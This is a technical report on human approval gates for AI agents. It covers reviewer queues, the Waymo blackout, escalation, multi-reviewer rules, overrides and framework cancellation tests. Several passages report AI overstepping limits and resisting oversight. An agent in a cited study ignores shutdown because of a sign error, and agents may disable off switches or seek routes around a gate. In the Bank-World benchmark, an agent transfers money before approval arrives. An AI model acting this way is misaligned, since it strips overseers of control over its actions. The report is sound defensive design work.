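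If the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request is a warning and the operator stops the robot. Tong's robot is unsure whether this operator would want to stop it, and asking is worthwhile if the probability that they would is above 100/840, or about 12%. If an approval gate sends a request for every action, the request no longer serves as a warning because the operator receives the same one whether or not the bracket is sound, so the robot has to report what its sensors found.

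### Why an incentive is weaker than an enforced gate

An agent that waits because it expects waiting to be better than acting will stop waiting when it expects the opposite, and its estimates may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's program makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

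In the 5% of cases with both the error and the bad outcome, the robot does the risky job whatever the human says. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down would forfeit a large gain. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, more than all the other cases can raise it. If its designers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can request the safe job and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. The average result is then 0.9. However, the faulty robot will take a route where the shutdown button doesn't work if one is available. Carey therefore argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program is wrong, and that the agent has no incentive to remove.

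The payment agent could fail in the same way. If it believes that only 0.01% of invoices are forged, it expects a review to save at most 4 euros, so it will pay at once if waiting costs 5 euros. If 2% are actually forged, paying at once loses an average of 800 euros per invoice to forgers. If only the gate holds the bank credentials, it stops the payment whatever the agent believes.

Even a well-calibrated agent may have reasons not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot has another source of information, it may do better to disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. Competition can also give an agent more to lose by waiting. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that each defer to humans when alone still do so as a group. If two companies' agents are trying to buy the last item in stock and one buys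 it without asking, the other loses the item by waiting for approval.

Even with a gate in place, an agent that loses by waiting has an incentive to look for a route the gate doesn't cover. The company can weaken that incentive by replying faster and by not requiring approval for payments where a review would cost more than it saves. For a 100-euro invoice with a 2% risk of fraud, even an instant and perfect review saves at most 2 euros on average.

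## When requests arrive faster than people can answer

The chance of a timely reply depends on the reviewer and on how many other requests the reviewer has to answer first. The calculations so far left out this second factor, which the gate's own rules largely determine.

### Arrivals, reviews and waiting

Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per hour, μ the average number one reviewer can answer per hour, and c the number of reviewers. The load is the share of their capacity that the requests take up:

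ρ = λ / (cμ)

If ρ is below 1, the reviewers catch up after every busy spell. If it is above 1, the backlog keeps growing.

Little's law connects the backlog to the delay. If N is the average number of open requests and W the average time a request stays open, then:

N = λW

If 8 requests arrive per hour and each stays open for half an hour, 4 are open on average. This follows from Little's law, which holds regardless of the order in which people answer requests, as long as the averages approach steady values over time.

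To find W itself, suppose that one reviewer answers requests in order, that requests arrive independently at random, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. A new request then finds N others open on average. Each of them needs another 1/μ hours, even the one under review, because with exponential times a review's past length does not affect how much longer it will take. Adding the new request's own review gives W = (N + 1)/μ, and replacing N with λW gives:

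W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The wait before the review starts is ρ/(μ − λ), and the chance that a request is still open after t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). For a reviewer who needs six minutes per request on average, so that μ is 10, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait before the review starts | Requests still open after six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | Practically none |
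| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 6 in a million |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 5% |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 hours | 55% |

When load rises from 80% to 95%, the number of requests grows by less than a fifth, but the wait becomes almost five times as long. The last column shows the chance that a payment proposed at 18:00 still has no reply at midnight, assuming the reviewer works all evening. If the gate fails closed, missing replies cost almost nothing per proposal at 80% load and about 39 euros at 95%.

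These waits occur because review times and the gaps between requests vary. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would halve, and if requests also arrived at even intervals, no request would wait below full load. When requests come in bursts, waits are longer than those in the table. Even at 50% load, a chance run of arrivals can make the queue longer than any limit the designer chooses in advance, so even a hard-working reviewer can't guarantee a maximum wait.

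### A backlog that never clears

Suppose 12 requests arrive every hour and the reviewer, working without a break, still answers 10. The backlog grows by two an hour, so after 30 hours a new request has 60 ahead of it and waits six hours. Every request after that misses a six-hour deadline.

Strictly speaking, every request still gets a reply eventually, because only a finite number are ahead of it. But this requires a reviewer who works through the backlog in order forever, and a gate that never lets a request expire. If requests expire, or if the reviewer takes the newest or most urgent first, some requests never get a reply even though no message is lost. In the long run their share is at least:

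1 − cμ/λ

That is one request in six at 12 an hour, half at 20 and 90% at 100.

Resending a request helps when messages get lost, but it can make a backlog worse. If the reviewer treats each copy as a new request, the copies add to the load when replies are already slow. The gate should therefore give each proposal an identifier and merge copies that share it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some situations a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross. It waits until someone answers, so this approval gate has no time limit.

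Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The timeline below draws on Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

- 12:00: The first signals fail. Waymo reports no notable problems for several hours.
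- 14:20: Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it.
- About 17:00: Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number. Replies slow down, and some cars stay at dark intersections.
- 17:14: An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. City staff call Waymo's hotline at 17:28 and again at 17:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.
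- 17:43: A dispatcher calls the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire. Ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold.
- About 17:55: Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or recall them.
- 18:00 to 20:00: The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day.

The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before the surge, so the backlog doesn't obviously explain that incident.

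Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the others people had to retrieve the car. The filing's figure counts stops, about two per car, although the county transportation authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later city hearing.

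The CPUC had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo didn't say in its filing. There were 1,593 stops in 11 hours, so by Little's law, about 12 cars were stuck at any one time if the average stop lasted five minutes, and about 72 if it lasted half an hour.

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these counts too low because staff prioritized running the service over filling in reports. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for reporting stuck cars and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold.

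One event had caused many cars to send the same request, so the requests were far from independent. However, a waiting car sends no new requests, which limits the backlog. In an invented example, 800 cars each drive for two hours on average between requests, and remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour. Once the queue settles, 100 cars an hour get an answer and drive on for two hours, so 200 cars are moving and 600 are waiting. By Little's law, the average wait is six hours.

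### Disagreement about the causes

Waymo argues that the 1,593 stops don't measure its effect on traffic, because some had other causes, such as congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary wait behind another vehicle. The city accepts that it can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It wants companies to prepare for larger fleets and larger emergencies, and it asked regulators to require emergency plans, joint exercises and disclosure of stoppages.

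Outside experts pointed to how Waymo handled the requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes, including a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could produce longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so it may matter which car gets an answer first. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, spoke of an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

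Outsiders can't calculate the load on Waymo's remote staff because the public figures don't include the number of requests or the number of staff. In the transcript of the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer claims that even the number of stopped cars is confidential. Waymo published the number of stops three weeks later, but SFCTA reports that at the city's hearing in March the company still declined to disclose how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it has per car.

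### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests. At the hearing, it described a new system that prioritizes urgent problems, and additional training for hotline staff.

Marking a region replaces many separate confirmations with one decision about the whole area. If a car misjudges a crossing there, a person is less likely to check before it goes. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment. In its accounts of the blackout, Waymo doesn't report how often remote staff told a car not to cross. That figure would help show how much safety the checks added.

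California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. Their emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*. Since that date, operators have had to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and equip each car with a two-way voice link, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

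In May, the CPUC's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August, the staff approved the expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the staff ruled this objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for road safety and wider policy belongs in the commission's rulemaking.

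That rulemaking produced a draft of the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) in September, covering exemptions, permits, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The draft does not address blackouts or remote staffing, and it leaves the proceeding open. The commission has since voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports (Hale, 2026, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November, but Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, attributes the ban to more recent incidents.

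### What each remedy gives up

Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example gets 9.5 requests an hour, and requests wait 114 minutes on average. The table compares ways to shorten that wait.

| Change | Average wait before review | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt 1.5 actions an hour from approval | 24 minutes | Nobody reviews the exempt actions |
| Group similar requests, cutting the average review to five minutes | About 19 minutes, plus the time a group takes to form | Each action gets less separate attention |
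| Review two urgent requests an hour first | 7 minutes for urgent requests, 143 for others | Other safe actions wait longer |
| Let agents submit only eight requests an hour | 24 minutes for submitted requests | The remaining proposals have to wait or lapse |
| Add a second reviewer to the same queue | Under 2 minutes | Wages, and reviewers who are idle half the time |

Of the changes here, only exempting actions from approval directly lets more of them run unreviewed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends exempting low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for those that are irreversible, high-impact or new. If the company exempts invoices under 100 euros, a forger who learns of the threshold can split a large invoice into many small ones, so the exemption also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier.

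Grouping requests saves time if the reviewer can open a supplier's file once and check ten invoices against it. To preserve procedural safety, the approval has to list all ten payments exactly, and the agent must not be able to add an eleventh afterwards. Outcome safety may still suffer, because a reviewer can easily overlook one forged invoice among nine genuine ones.

Giving urgent requests priority leaves the average over all requests at 114 minutes. When the load exceeds capacity, the lowest-priority requests may never be reviewed. If the gate fails closed, the only harm is that safe actions are blocked. With a veto window, unreviewed actions go ahead even if they are unsafe, so the reviewer should look first at the requests that could do the most harm.

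Ordering requests by deadline works while the reviewer can meet all the deadlines. Otherwise, the reviewer may spend six minutes on a request that expires after five, then do the same with the next one. The gate should skip requests that will expire before the reviewer can finish them. It should also take deadlines from contracts or invoices where it can, since an agent that sets its own deadlines can move its requests up the queue by calling them all urgent.

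Limiting the number of open requests can restore a known maximum response time for those the gate accepts. If the gate allows at most 20 open requests and no review takes longer than ten minutes, a reviewer who stays on duty will answer each one within 200 minutes. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

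Such a limit does not reduce safety if the agent can safely do nothing while it waits. Waymo's suspension of service was a limit of this kind, but it came about an hour after requests surged, and cars already on the road still needed answers. The new alert could help because it responds to the rise in requests, before a long backlog forms.

Extra staff shorten the wait most when they share a queue. At 19 requests an hour, requests wait an average of 114 minutes if two reviewers have separate queues and 56 minutes if they share one. Staffing for an ordinary day isn't enough for a blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Backup staff who rarely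 do the work may make more mistakes, and passing requests to them takes time.

A short queue isn't proof of enough staff, because tired reviewers can also clear requests by checking them less carefully.

### When the load keeps compounding

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, asks how long hiring can keep up when AI makes it cheap to produce material for review. The load is the number of submissions times the reviewer time each one needs, and it grows by a fixed percentage g every year. Capacity starts at s times the load, with s above 1, and grows each year by a fixed share a of its starting level. The load overtakes capacity at the time t that solves:

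(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

For any g above 0, there is exactly one such time. After taking logarithms, the left side is t × ln(1 + g), which grows linearly, and the right side is ln(s) + ln(1 + at), which grows ever more slowly. The load starts below capacity, so the line must eventually cross the curve, and it stays above the curve after that.

Suppose capacity starts at twice the load, the load grows by 30% a year, and the company adds 10% of its original staff each year. The load overtakes capacity after 3.9 years. Doubling hiring extends this to about 5.5 years, while halving the load's growth rate extends it to 9.9. With no hiring, even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays the point at which it overtakes capacity by only 11.4 years if the load keeps growing by 30% a year.

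The result fails if capacity also grows by a fixed percentage at least as high as g. For human reviewers, the workforce would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output. Naito rejects AI checkers as a solution where a person remains accountable, arguing that someone must check the checker too. The argument doesn't apply where software can establish correctness mechanically.

It also assumes that anyone can submit, as with patent applications or court filings. A company can limit its own agents, but its payment gate still faces this problem if outsiders can send it any number of invoices. The evidence for lasting compound growth is limited. Naito cites Japanese patent applications, which rose in December 2025 to about 2.7 times the previous month's figure. This shows how fast submissions can rise, but not that they will keep rising.

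Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers work and making people who submit heavily wait. Software scores each submission by features it can count, such as pages or patent claims. Anyone who exceeds the limits has to wait personally, under a verified identity, for each extra submission, so they can no longer generate a thousand more with almost no effort. Honest people with long or numerous submissions have to wait as well.

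The cap protects reviewers from overload even if the scores are wrong, but it can't ensure that everyone gets a review. If demand keeps compounding while reviewers' hours stay fixed, the share of demand admitted to review must fall towards zero to keep the backlog bounded. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review capacity alone. That advantage disappears in most of the simulations if the scheme's effect on the load wears off within about six years.

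## Passing the request on: escalation and several reviewers

If a reviewer doesn't answer, the gate can pass the request to someone else before abandoning it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists escalation as one of six ways to interrupt an agent. The system suspends the action, sends it to a higher authority and resumes only when that authority responds. The higher authority may not answer either, so the procedure also needs a stopping point.

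### The procedure

The company decides in advance on an ordered list of reviewers, a time limit for each and a default. For every proposal, the gate then does the following:

1. It gives the proposal an identifier and sends it to the first reviewer with the evidence needed for a decision.

2. If that reviewer approves or refuses within the limit, the gate follows the answer and closes the request.

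3. If the limit passes without an answer, the gate sends the same proposal to the next reviewer on the list.

4. If the last limit passes, the gate applies the default, such as refusing the payment or moving the money into escrow.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which approvers can also ask for more evidence. The time limit should keep running while they wait for the evidence, or a reviewer with many questions could delay a payment past midnight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the route at deployment and naming the person or role that owns the decision. It warns that without an owner, escalation can't end in a decision that anyone is accountable for.

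If the reviewers' time limits are T₁ to Tₘ, the procedure ends after at most T₁ + … + Tₘ, whatever the reviewers do. To guarantee that it ends with a human decision, the designer must still assume that at least one of the m reviewers will answer within their limit. This is a weaker assumption than before, and the designer doesn't need to know which reviewer will answer.

### How many requests stay unanswered

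Suppose three reviewers each answer within their limit with probability 0.9, independently of one another. All three miss a request with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. In the payment example, about 1 proposal in 1,000, instead of 100 in 1,000, would then reach midnight without a reply. If the gate fails closed, the average cost of unanswered requests falls from 78.40 euros per proposal to 0.78 euros.

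Now suppose that on 2% of evenings the company's messaging service is down and no reviewer receives anything. The share of unanswered requests becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

A fourth reviewer would lower this only to about 2.0%, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 2%. Phoning the second reviewer instead of sending another message would help more, if the phone works when the messaging service doesn't.

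The reviewers' time limits also have to fit in before midnight. Starting at 18:00, three reviewers get two hours each. That is enough if each reviewer is either away for the evening or answers within two hours. But if all three are available and just slow, with exponentially distributed reply times and 90% of replies within six hours, each has only a 54% chance of answering within two hours. Asking three in turn then leaves 0.464³, or 10%, of requests unanswered, the same as giving one reviewer all six hours.

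Fewer requests go unanswered if the gate leaves the first two reviewers' requests open when it escalates. The three reviewers then have six, four and two hours to answer, and only 1% of requests stay unanswered. Asking all three at 18:00 reduces this to 0.1%, but all three may then spend time on the same invoice.

### Escalation in two health systems

Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, report how a real escalation procedure performed. The researchers searched health records for patients who had a possible sign of cancer but no follow-up, and found 369 whose clinicians were in the trial's intervention group. They then contacted the clinicians in three steps:

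| Step | Cases | Cases with follow-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secure e-mail, then a week's wait | 369 | 41 (11.1%) |
| Up to three telephone calls to the clinician or a nurse | 328 | 225 (68.6%) |
| Message to the clinic's director | 11 | 5 |

In total, 271 patients (73.4%) received follow-up. In the control group, where nobody sent reminders, 52.2% did, so part of the follow-up would have happened anyway.

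Of the 98 cases left over, 92 had stopped at the telephone step. The callers had reached someone, but no follow-up came, and the procedure involved the director only if nobody could be reached. Eleven cases are too few to show how much the directors would have achieved with the other 92. An approval gate can fail in the same way if it stops escalating once a reviewer opens the request or replies "I'll look at it". It should keep escalating until a reviewer approves or refuses the request.

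### One person or the whole team

When a request goes to a whole team, each member may leave it to the others. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment on this problem at Meta, covering 12,500 programmers who submitted code changes. In the test group, when a programmer asked only a team for review, the software also assigned one of three suggested experts at random. Time in review fell by 11.6%, and the time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly.

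*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) found little or no difference in speed between group and individual requests among 66,318 changes to the Firefox browser. Changes sent to a group were less likely to cause faults later. The study was observational, and although it controlled for factors such as the size of a change, the two kinds of request may have differed in other ways. Meta's randomized experiment is better evidence about speed. A company can combine the two kinds of request by sending a request to the team and making one named member responsible for answering it.

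### Why a refusal should end the search

The procedure above escalates only when a reviewer does not reply. If it also escalated after a refusal, the agent could ask one reviewer after another until one approved.

Suppose each reviewer answers with probability 0.9 and, when answering, wrongly approves 10% of unsafe proposals. Each request for an unsafe proposal then gets a yes with probability 0.09. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* gives the formula for two people when either one's approval is enough, and it extends directly to three:

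1 − (1 − 0.09)³ ≈ 25%

If the gate stops at the first answer, whether approval or refusal, it approves about 10% of unsafe proposals (0.999 × 0.1). Extra reviewers then make an answer more likely, but an unsafe proposal gets no further chances after a refusal.

The agent could get the same extra chances by resubmitting a refused invoice with slightly different wording. The gate should link proposals about the same invoice and show the earlier refusal to whoever reviews the new one.

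Some refusals are mistakes. To correct them, a company can allow appeals to someone who sees the refusal and the reasons for it and has the authority to overrule the first reviewer. Zabolotnii has a similar rule for failed checks. Escalating a failure doesn't clear it, and a qualified reviewer has to resolve it or take responsibility under a recorded policy.

### Late, repeated and conflicting replies

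With several reviewers, more than one reply can arrive. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that runs AI agents, matches each answer to a request by its identifier and rejects answers to requests that are unknown, withdrawn or already answered. An escalating gate needs a few more rules:

| What happens | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| The first reviewer answers after the gate has asked the second, who hasn't replied | Accepts the answer, if the first request is still open |
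| An approval arrives after the gate has refused the proposal at the deadline | Rejects it and tells the reviewer that the agent must submit a new proposal |
| One reviewer approves twice | Counts one approval |
| One reviewer approves and another refuses before the action executes | Blocks the action and starts an appeal, if the company allows one |
| A refusal arrives after the action has executed | Records it and alerts someone who may be able to reverse the action |
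| The gate restarts while a request is open | Keeps the request open or sends it again |

The last rule matters because *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found that a restart could turn an open request into a "cancel", which the system then treated as a refusal. If refusals are final, this fault would block a genuine payment that nobody had refused.

Two valid approvals must not cause two payments. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control when a company changes AI providers, gives each authorised attempt one right to send the request and uses up that right just before sending.

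A late approval doesn't authorise an action that has already happened. In a simulated bank in *Bank-World* (2026), an agent had approval to transfer $43,650, found evidence for a larger sum and asked to transfer $51,800. It made the larger transfer at 09:38:59, while that request was pending, and the manager approved the request at 09:42:10. The benchmark gave this attempt no credit. If the gate had held the transfer until the manager replied, the same approval would have been valid.

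### Approval by k of n reviewers

A gate can require more than one approval by asking n reviewers and executing the action once k of them have approved. For example, *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* requires several qualified people to approve actions above a risk threshold.

Suppose at most a reviewers can wrongly approve an unsafe proposal, and at most r can wrongly refuse a safe one or never answer. An unsafe proposal then gets at most a approvals, so the gate is safe if k > a. A safe proposal gets at least n − r approvals, so the gate is live if k ≤ n − r. Both conditions hold when:

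a < k ≤ n − r

Such a k exists only if n > a + r. With a = 1 and r = 1, the gate needs three reviewers and should require two approvals. If the payment has a deadline, r must also include anyone who would answer too late.

Two reviewers are not enough in this case under any rule. If Anna approves and Ben refuses, either the proposal is unsafe and Anna is wrong, or it is safe and Ben is wrong. The gate's record is the same either way. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches therefore protects against one wrong confirmation but not against one person failing to reply.

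A forger who takes over a reviewer's account can both approve forged invoices and refuse genuine ones. Zanolini counts such reviewers separately from a and r. If there are b of them, each counts twice, once for each kind of error, so the requirement becomes n ≥ a + r + 2b + 1.

In these conditions, a and r are firm limits. If every reviewer can make any mistake with some probability, a rule can only make errors rarer. In the table, reviewers act independently, and each answers with probability 0.9. Those who answer approve 95% of genuine invoices and 10% of forged ones. As before, 2% of invoices are forged, and the losses leave out the reviewers' time.

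| Rule | Genuine invoices approved | Forged invoices approved | Average loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 85.5% | 9.0% | 186 euros |
| Three in turn, stopping at the first answer | 94.9% | 10.0% | 120 euros |
| Three in turn, until one approves | 99.7% | 24.6% | 200 euros |
| Two of three must approve | 94.3% | 2.3% | 63 euros |
| All three must approve | 62.5% | 0.07% | 295 euros |

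Requiring two of three is cheapest here, although each payment needs at least two reviews, while a gate that stops at the first answer usually needs one. The best k depends on how much the two errors cost. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compare them with the ratio κ, which in this report's symbols is:

κ = pL / ((1 − p)B) = 800 / 784 ≈ 1.02

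The two errors therefore have almost equal weight in the payment example. Li and Hai prove that as κ rises, the best k stays the same or increases. If a fraud cost fifteen times as much, requiring all three approvals would be cheaper than requiring two.

### Reviewers who fail together

The table would understate the risk if all three reviewers relied on the same supplier register. Suppose that in 5% of frauds the forger has also altered this register, and that in those cases everyone who answers approves. The two-of-three gate then approves 7.0% of forged invoices instead of 2.3%. A gate that needs all three approvals approves 3.7% instead of 0.07%, about fifty times as many, because its protection depended on three separate mistakes being unlikely.

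Li and Hai measured shared errors among 28 language models that accepted or rejected items in four kinds of test, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They treated each reviewer's judgement as having a common part and an individual part, with ρ as the correlation between two reviewers' judgements. Between models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. When one model judged the same item repeatedly, the median ρ was 1.00, so asking it three times adds almost no information beyond asking it once.

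A larger panel can't remove shared errors. If each reviewer is right with probability q, which is above one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches this limit as the panel grows:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(q) / √ρ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for one reviewer. If reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a warning sign, because the proposal may have misled all of them.

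Zanolini's two lists, introduced earlier, replace the numbers a and r. Let M be the set of all reviewers, A any set who may together approve an unsafe proposal, and R any set who may together refuse a safe one or never answer. A safe and live rule exists exactly when:

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and every R

The rule is to execute the action unless all the approvers belong to a single set A. This is safe because the approvers of an unsafe proposal always belong to one such set. The rule is also live, because everyone outside some set R eventually approves a safe proposal, and these approvers cannot all belong to one set A. If they did, A and R together would cover everyone, which the condition excludes.

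If some A and R do cover everyone, no rule works, however long the deadline, because the gate's record can be the same for a safe proposal and an unsafe one, as with Anna and Ben.

An example with four reviewers shows why the lists can matter more than the count. Anna and Ben check payments against the purchase order, while Carla and David check them against the supplier register. Anna and Carla work in Paris, and Ben and David work in Rome. In this example, a false record can mislead both reviewers who use it, and an outage can stop both reviewers in one office from replying, but nothing worse can happen.

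No choice of k works here. Two people can wrongly approve, so k must be at least 3, but an outage leaves only two people to approve a genuine payment. Giving some votes more weight doesn't help either. For safety, each pair that shares a record must have less than the required weight, so the total must be less than twice that weight. But each office must reach the required weight alone for liveness, so the total must also be at least twice that weight.

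Under Zanolini's rule, the gate pays once it has an approval based on each record. This works because one false record can't produce both approvals, and either office can supply both. If Anna and Ben both worked in Paris and Carla and David in Rome, an outage in Paris would leave only people who use the supplier register, and no rule would be both safe and live. The company could fix this by changing who works where, without hiring anyone.

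In Zanolini's tests with language models checking payments, requiring approvals from two sources blocked fewer correct payments than the best vote-counting rule with the same level of safety. However, a panel of twelve models did not meet the condition in the worst case.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that actions with greater consequences require stronger authorisation with fewer shared weaknesses. It also recommends taking into account urgency and the harm that delay could cause. These aims can conflict because each additional approval means waiting for another reply.

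### Emergency override

Some companies let one person override the normal procedure in an emergency. An override that stops actions carries different risks from one that permits them.

*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, includes an override that can only stop an agent. The agent's owner can use it at any time to reject all pending requests and block new actions, and the block persists after a restart. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a stop instead withdraws the open requests and tells the model that nobody refused them. This suits a gate whose refusals are final, because the agent can resubmit its proposals when the emergency is over.

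One person can safely have the power to stop payments, because the worst result is that genuine payments arrive late. Stopping a drug infusion or a car on a motorway can do more harm than that, so the override has to start a safe fallback action.

An override that permits actions can prevent serious harm when reviewers can't respond. If a hospital's agent proposes to restore a failed medication system and two of its three approvers are unreachable, a senior doctor may reasonably approve the action alone. But a person with this power is a sufficient set of approvers on their own, so outcome safety requires that they never wrongly approve an action.

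Suppose the company normally requires two of three approvals, but 10% of payments go through an override that needs only one person's approval, and that person approves 10% of forged invoices. If forgeries are equally common on both routes, the share of forged invoices approved rises from 2.3% to about 3.1%. If forgers learn to mark every invoice as urgent, so that all of them go through the override, the share rises to 10%.

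The agent's claim of urgency should therefore not be enough to trigger the override. The company can limit the override to a short list of actions, make it expire after an hour and have someone else review each use the next day. *AESP* requires a biometric check at the device for critical policy changes, and an override that permits an action could use the same check. Such an override satisfies procedural safety if the gate's rules define it in advance as a valid approval; otherwise it bypasses the gate.

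### An automated last tier

The last reviewer on the list could be a program, which would answer almost every request that people had missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every action as agents do longer and more complex tasks, and lists AI-assisted oversight as an option. It also calls for human decisions at points chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This supports automated approval for minor actions more than for a 40,000-euro payment.

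In the payment example, the automatic check described earlier flags 80% of forged invoices and 5% of genuine ones. If the last tier pays the invoices this check doesn't flag and refuses the rest, an unanswered proposal costs the company an average of 160 euros in fraud and 39.20 euros in late fees. Refusing every unanswered proposal costs an average of 784 euros each.

This advantage disappears if more than about 8.7% of the unanswered invoices are forged, because refusing them is then cheaper. Forgers could reach that share by submitting invoices when they know reviewers are away, or by causing the outage themselves. During an outage, the program also decides every request, not just the one in 1,000 that three reviewers would otherwise miss.

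Zabolotnii rejects letting learned components, such as language models, approve consequential actions. If such a component can authorise an action, nothing in the system blocks the action when the component is wrong. Its judgement may be used as evidence but not as permission. A last tier that uses the same model as the agent would be an especially weak check, because one model's repeated judgements agree strongly in Li and Hai's data.

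A fixed rule that people have approved in advance is easier to defend. The company might authorise payments under 500 euros to accounts it has paid before, up to a monthly limit, when no reviewer answers. For anything larger, the program could still refuse the payment, find another reviewer or start the escrow payment, but it could not approve the proposal itself.

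## From a recorded decision to the executed action

Recording a decision does not by itself hold back a payment, so a company that chooses the right reviewers, deadline and default can still make a payment that nobody approved. Most agents run inside a framework, a software library that executes the agent's steps, calls its tools and provides functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan tested whether these functions stop actions in six widely used frameworks.

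### Four requirements for a pause or stop

Khan's tests check four requirements:

- While a run is waiting for approval, none of its gated actions executes.
- An action that the reviewer has refused never executes.
- No action executes twice when the run resumes.
- Once the caller has seen a run end through cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework has a formal specification that guarantees all this. Khan infers the requirements from function names, the vendors' documentation and common advice to developers.

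Each test is a small program whose steps are ordinary functions, with no language model, and the "action" is a line that a function writes to a log. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation, then compared the log with the time of the pause, refusal, cancellation or timeout. Since the program requests the same actions every time, a failure comes from the framework and not from a model's unpredictable choices. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

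| Framework | Another action ran during the approval pause | An action ran twice after approval | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
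| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but the timeout error came only after the action had finished |

The results in the second column arise because LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. Suppose a step pays a supplier a 500-euro deposit and then asks for approval to pay the rest. When the approval arrives, the step starts over and pays the deposit again. The three frameworks that passed this test keep the results of completed work.

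Whether cancellation worked depended on how the tool ran. In the Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread kept running after the caller had seen the run end. Tools written so that Python can interrupt them stopped properly in all three frameworks where Khan tried them. A developer could therefore break cancellation by changing how a tool runs, without changing the approval rules.

Khan tested particular releases from 2026, so later versions may behave differently.

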